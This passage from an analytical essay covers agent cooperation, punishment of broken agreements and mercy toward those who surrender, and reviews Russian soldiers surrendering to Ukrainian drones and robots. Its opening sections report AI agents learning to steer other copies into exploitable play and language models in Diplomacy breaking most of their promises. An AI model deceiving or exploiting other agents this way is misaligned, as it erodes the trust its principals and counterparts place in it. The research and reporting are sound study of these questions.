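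Recent methods need less privileged information. In the simplest games, M-FOS could read its opponent's strategy directly, which a real counterparty would seldom allow. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a small language model only the last moves and a running count of earlier outcomes, and it still learned to steer another copy of itself into exploitable play. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (November 2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues used a program to search for a learning rule that needs only the agent's own payoffs and experience. Across five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the rule had the highest average score of any tournament entrant and the highest self-play score. Its cooperation with itself was partly built in, because when the researchers trained it against itself, they credited each copy with the average of both scores.

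### Punishing broken agreements in Diplomacy

In 2022, János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind published an early study of promises, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. Their agents could propose formal contracts that limited what each side would do next. Agents that negotiated beat agents that could not, but they were vulnerable to "deviators", which agreed to a contract and then broke it when doing so benefited them.

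The researchers tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with any player that had broken a contract. Others went further and worked against the offender for the rest of the game, even when this somewhat hurt their own position. The second defence greatly reduced the advantage of breaking contracts, and agreements became mostly reliable. The punishing agents were conditional in the sense used here, since they kept their agreements with players who kept theirs. But both sides of a contract chose to give something up, so the result applies to cheating between rough equals, not to the treatment of a player that has surrendered.

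Meta's CICERO, also from 2022, and the language models in the 2025 Diplomacy experiments described earlier made promises in ordinary language, and no fixed rule required them to punish broken ones. The language models broke most of their promises to support other players. These results aren't directly comparable to those from agents with formal contracts, because a program can check a contract exactly, while a promise in a chat message may be vague or conditional, so it can be hard to tell whether someone has broken it and should be punished.

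### An experiment on sparing those who yield

In most of these studies, agents are rewarded for cooperation in general. The agents have equal power, and cooperating does not make an agent more vulnerable in the next round. In Harvest, one agent can knock out another, but the victim cannot surrender. Few experiments give a stronger agent the choice Caesar had at Corfinium, to spare or harm an opponent who has just surrendered.

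A suitable experiment could use the numbers from the theory of promises. A strong agent meets a long series of weak ones and demands a stake worth 10 to each. If a weak agent yields, it can no longer defend itself, and the strong agent gains 1 by sparing it or 5 by doing it 30 points of harm. If the weak agent resists, the strong agent can let it go, or lose 1 by doing the same harm.

In the first stage, the researchers would fix the strong agent's policy and let the weak agents learn. They would test four policies: sparing everyone, harming everyone, sparing only those who yield, and sparing only those who resist. The weak agents would see either no record, a single score for how often the strong agent had spared others, or separate scores for those who yielded and those who resisted. The single score could mislead them. For example, if half of ten earlier agents had yielded, a strong agent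 that spared only those who yielded would have the same 50% score as one that spared only those who resisted, although yielding would be safe only with the first.

In the second stage, the strong agents would also learn from what they earned, with no bonus for reputation. The researchers could vary how many weak agents see the record and whether anyone knows which meeting is the last. They should also make a few weak agents unable to resist, so that a strong agent nobody trusts still has a chance to show mercy.

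Researchers could read how the weak agents valued yielding and resisting from their learned estimates, which is hard to find out from soldiers or governments. They could then check whether seeing an agent spare those who resisted also made yielding look safer. In a Q-learner that stores the two values separately, seeing resisters spared would never change the value of yielding. In a neural network it might, because the network generalises from one situation to another. Comparing the two learners would show how much leniency towards resisters adds to an agent's reputation for sparing those who yield.

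## Soldiers surrendering to drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Since 2022 Ukraine has released many videos of Russian soldiers surrendering to a flying drone or a ground robot. These videos are the closest field evidence of people deciding whether to surrender to a machine. Most come from the army that took the prisoners or from companies that sell it the machines, and both have reasons to show only the successes. Researchers can look up what a learning agent expects from surrender, but for a soldier they have at most a video and what he later tells his captors.

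### An appointment with a drone

Ukraine launched the state programme "I Want to Live" in September 2022. It promises surrendering Russian soldiers treatment in line with the Geneva Conventions, including food and medical care. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) describes how the programme uses drones. A soldier contacts a hotline and receives a time and coordinates. He waits there until he sees the drone, then raises his hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to accept his surrender, then uses it to lead him slowly to Ukrainian soldiers. If the surrendering soldier loses sight of the drone, he has to wait for another.

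The up-and-down movement assures the soldier that the operator will not attack him while he follows. He can believe this only if he has already heard of the programme and trusts the people who run it. Russia's telecoms regulator has tried to stop soldiers from hearing of it, blocking 256 of the programme's web domains in its first year, according to Ukrinform's *Over 200 Russian soldiers surrender to Ukraine*.

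Many more people have asked about surrendering than have done it. The programme's spokesman had counted over 4,000 requests by early January 2023. Ukrinform reports that the programme counted 216 surrenders in its first 12 months, with more than a thousand soldiers waiting to cross. 112.ua's *More than 40 thousand Russians have applied* reports 40,157 applications after two years. Some applicants may never have reached the front or found a safe moment to leave it, so the gap doesn't show that they distrusted the promise.

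### From the first robot capture to the winter count

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured a position and taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region using only unmanned machines. Two earlier assaults on the position had failed, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* gives the brigade's account. Operators hit the entrance to a dugout with an FPV drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, and then with a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines. As a second robot approached, two surviving Russians held up a cardboard sign that read "We want to surrender". The operators did not detonate the second robot and used a small reconnaissance drone to lead the men to Ukrainian lines. Infantry entered the position only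 afterwards.

The brigade's footage shows the explosion and the sign. *A drone lab on the front lines* (2025), a Philadelphia Inquirer column published the following month, describes 17 prisoners and a robot that broadcast "Surrender or die". The difference matters because a broadcast would have told the soldiers that compliance could save them. In the brigade's version, the soldiers saw a second bomb coming and offered to surrender, though nobody had promised them anything.

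In January 2026, the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid released a video of three Russians walking up to one of its armed ground robots, the Droid TW-7.62, and lying down. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* attributes the capture to an "autonomous" machine acting without infantry, but later describes the robot as working under remote supervision. dev.ua's *Ukrainian NRK Droid TW-7.62 captured three Russians at once* (2026) credits the robot's operator and quotes DevDroid as saying the mission "was completed remotely". In *A Ukrainian arms maker was surprised to see Russian soldiers surrender* (2026), DevDroid's head of research, Oleg Fedoryshyn, suspects that Ukrainian soldiers were nearby and that aerial drones were helping, but the army doesn't give manufacturers full details of its operations. Futurism's *Sir Render* notes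 that a second drone seems to be watching the men in the video.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 occupiers surrendered this winter thanks to UAV-operating units* (2026) gives the largest count, for the winter of 2025–26, and describes four cases.

| Date | How the soldiers and operators communicated | Result, according to the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Signs in the windows of a house, then instructions from a drone operator | One man captured |
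| January 2026 | Loudspeaker on an FPV drone | Four captured |
| February 2026 | Drone and loudspeaker | Five captured |
| February 2026 | Two men followed a drone | A Russian drone killed one, and the other reached Ukrainian lines |

Nobody outside the Ukrainian government has confirmed the total, and another official outlet contradicts one of the cases. *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them*, from the Ukrainian military's news agency ArmyInform, reports that only two of the four men in the January case survived.

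Even if accurate, the number is small. ArmyInform's *On average, 60 to 90 Russian servicemen surrender every week* (2025) implies about 780 to 1,170 surrenders over a 13-week winter, so drone units would account for roughly one in ten. The ministry also reports that drones "eliminated" 88,898 Russian soldiers that winter, almost 900 for each one who surrendered to a drone unit. A Russian soldier who sees a drone therefore has good reason to expect an attack.

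### Zelensky's claim and later cases

On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that unmanned machines had taken an enemy position by themselves "for the first time in the history of this war" and that the occupiers had surrendered. The 3rd Assault Brigade had claimed the same achievement nine months earlier. Ars Technica's *Ukraine’s military robot surge aims to offset drone risks to humans* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified Zelensky's statement, which came with a promotional video. Experts quoted in The Moscow Times's *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) said the statement was mainly a public relations move.

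Zelensky didn't identify the operation. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests it was a December 2025 assault north of Kharkiv, which the Wall Street Journal had covered after watching Ukrainian footage. But the Journal reported no surrender, and the brigade's spokesperson told the newspaper that the troops who went in afterwards found corpses. Either Zelensky meant another operation or the surrender is doubtful.

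A much larger surrender followed in September 2026, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive called Operation Vivaldi. Ukraine says it captured more than 250 Russians, about as many as it usually captures in three or four weeks. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) report for CNN, in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, that Ukrainian forces had dropped armed ground robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines and steered them from distant command centres. CNN could not verify the surrender, although prominent Russian military bloggers complained about the supply failures behind it.

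Hunger and encirclement explain the surrender better than trust in a machine, though the robots may have helped to trap these men. In NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), the chief of staff of the Ukrainian corps says the Russians were completely surrounded and had been fighting each other over tinned meat. He also says whole units seem to have surrendered on their officers' orders, in which case many of the men did not decide for themselves.

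RIA Novosti's *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a Russian drone led a Ukrainian soldier in a hopeless position to Russian lines. RIA Novosti is a state news agency, so its account needs the same caution as the Ukrainian army's.

### Who controlled the machines

People controlled the machines in every capture described in any detail. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that people operate most ground robots in the war remotely, over a radio link that the enemy can jam or a fibre-optic cable that a blast can cut. The robots tend to perform only single tasks autonomously, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator. The Droid TW-7.62 can detect, lock onto and track a target by itself, which is probably why headlines called it an "AI robot". The Decoder's *Ukraine captures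 a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that humans still make all attack decisions.

There is one reported exception. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist story in which a Ukrainian drone maker confirmed a test from two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers without any human decision. Drones with those instructions are merciless agents, since they would attack a surrendering soldier as readily as one who was fighting. Ukraine's rules currently forbid full autonomy in the final stage of an attack.

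### Whose promise the soldiers relied on

Some of the soldiers did not know they were facing a machine. In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), an instructor from Ukraine's 131st Reconnaissance Battalion describes Russians near Huliaipole who gave up after hearing a machine gun that was mounted on a robot. The Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot took them prisoner. These Russians cannot have based their expectations on the robot's record.

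Where soldiers did know, they were still dealing with people. They wrote signs for whoever was watching through the camera, or followed a human voice from a loudspeaker. Militarnyi's *Russian Soldiers Surrender to Ukrainian Forces in Kupiansk* describes three men who surrendered after one of them wrote to the "I Want to Live" chatbot, a channel to a state programme. Any reputation therefore belonged to the operators and the Ukrainian state, who used the machine as equipment.

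The machine may still have made their promise easier to keep, because it removes some of the risk behind the captor's dilemma that Ferguson describes. Fedoryshyn says that if a prisoner sets off a grenade beside a robot, he will only "destroy some metal". The 131st Battalion's instructor says Ukrainians also have a reason to spare prisoners because Ukraine exchanges them for its own captured soldiers. A Russian who knows about the exchanges can trust the promise if he believes he is worth more to the Ukrainians alive, even if he doesn't think they are merciful. That reason would disappear if the exchanges stopped.

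This restraint can extend to soldiers who surrender only after killing someone. In Channel 24's *Кричали так, що було чути далеко* (2026), the commander of the same battalion's robot platoon describes a capture, possibly the one already mentioned, in which Russians in a village fatally wounded a Ukrainian scout. Drones and a robot with a heavy machine gun then fired on them for five to seven minutes, until they shouted that they wanted to surrender. Scouts close enough to talk to them took four or five alive. In the First World War, Canadian troops killed German machine-gunners who surrendered this late.

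These events establish that soldiers surrender to machines, but without a comparison group they don't show that restraint caused the surrenders, or how much a reputation for mercy contributed. Nobody has published a count of the dugouts where soldiers refused a drone's offer of surrender, or compared them with similar dugouts where the operators made no offer. Ukraine has released videos that it says show Russian soldiers killing themselves to avoid capture, so some evidently did refuse. In most of the detailed cases, the men had also just survived an explosion or heavy fire, which made resistance look deadly (a high r in the decision formula) just as surrender became possible.

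### Killed on the way

A soldier who surrenders to a drone may have to cross open ground in view of his own army. In the January case, the four Russians were following instructions from the loudspeaker when a Russian FPV drone hit them. The corps chief of staff told NV that more men would have surrendered during Operation Vivaldi if Russian forces had not tried to kill those they saw giving up. In Channel 24's *Наймасовіша здача в полон* (2026), prisoners from that operation also describe shootings by their own command, though they were speaking in Ukrainian custody.

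These accounts come from one side, and we can't estimate a rate from a few reported cases. But like Stalin's threats against soldiers who surrendered, the danger of being killed by one's own side limits what a captor's reputation can achieve. If a soldier's own side kills 30% of those who try to surrender, even a captor who spares everyone can offer him only a 70% chance of survival. Surrendering would make sense to him only if he thought his chance of dying in his dugout was above 30%.

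### Whether a machine can accept a surrender

The laws of war forbid attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Jasutis and colleagues, writing for DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises on the governance of armed forces, turn this into a test with three questions:

1. Has the person done something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight?
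2. Is it reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the other side to notice the offer and respond to it?
3. Has he submitted unconditionally to his captor's authority?

The law doesn't require a captor to be physically present when a soldier surrenders. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled their surrender to an unarmed American drone, and ground troops landed and took them prisoner. During the later Iraq war, two insurgents tried to surrender to an American Apache helicopter. A military lawyer advised the crew that people "cannot surrender to aircraft", and the crew killed both insurgents. Jasutis and colleagues endorse the view that this advice was wrong.

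Custody is the harder problem. Under the American military manual, a surrender counts only if the other side can feasibly accept it. Jasutis and colleagues reject that condition and say that a unit unable to escort its prisoners must let them go unharmed. By their reading, a drone operator with a failing battery has to leave a surrendering man alone, even if the man may return to his unit.

Under the British manual, a soldier who fights until the moment he surrenders is still entitled to quarter. Modern law therefore removes the pressure to surrender early that siege custom created, although a soldier who waits still risks dying before anyone notices his raised hands.

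So far human operators have made these judgements. Jasutis and colleagues say that if AI systems took over, it would be important to establish whether they could interpret signs of surrender, but leave that question open. The Ukrainian cases suggest that those signs vary. A system that recognised only raised hands would have missed the cardboard sign in July 2025 and the messages in the windows that December.

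Submission is even harder to judge. Jasutis and colleagues imagine 40 men who have laid down their weapons and are walking towards enemy trenches when 20 of them suddenly start to run. The runners may be attacking or fleeing fire from their own side. The four Russians whom a drone hit in January had good reason to run, and a machine that treated any sudden movement as hostile might have killed the survivors.

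False surrenders make captors more suspicious. After Iraqis pretended to surrender and ambushed US Marines in 2003, American soldiers became much more willing to shoot anyone who behaved unexpectedly while giving up. An operator who risks only a robot can wait longer before deciding, but the soldiers who later search and guard the prisoner are still in danger if the surrender is false.

### Ukrainian soldiers and Russian captivity

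Ukrainian soldiers considering surrender face a captor with a far worse record than Ukraine's. Human Rights Watch's *Russia's Systematic Torture of Ukrainian POWs* (2025) draws on in-depth interviews with 12 former prisoners, and on hundreds more by United Nations bodies and Ukrainian organisations. The former prisoners describe beatings, electric shocks, mock executions and starvation in many prisons over several years. Russia has refused to let international monitors see its prisoners. One former prisoner, Maksym Butkevych, said that officials threatened him with execution and made him state on camera that he was treated well. Since a captor can evidently force such statements, soldiers on both sides have a reason to discount any video of contented prisoners.

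The decision formula predicts that such treatment would make Ukrainians less willing to surrender, but Human Rights Watch offers no evidence on whether it has. Russian forces took its 12 interviewees prisoner between March and July 2022, before most of this record existed, and the interviewees do not include soldiers who refused to surrender. ArmyInform reports that since June 2023 Ukraine has captured Russians more often than Russia has captured Ukrainians. Fear of Russian prisons could contribute to that difference, but so could which army was attacking, how many troops each had at the front and whose units were surrounded.
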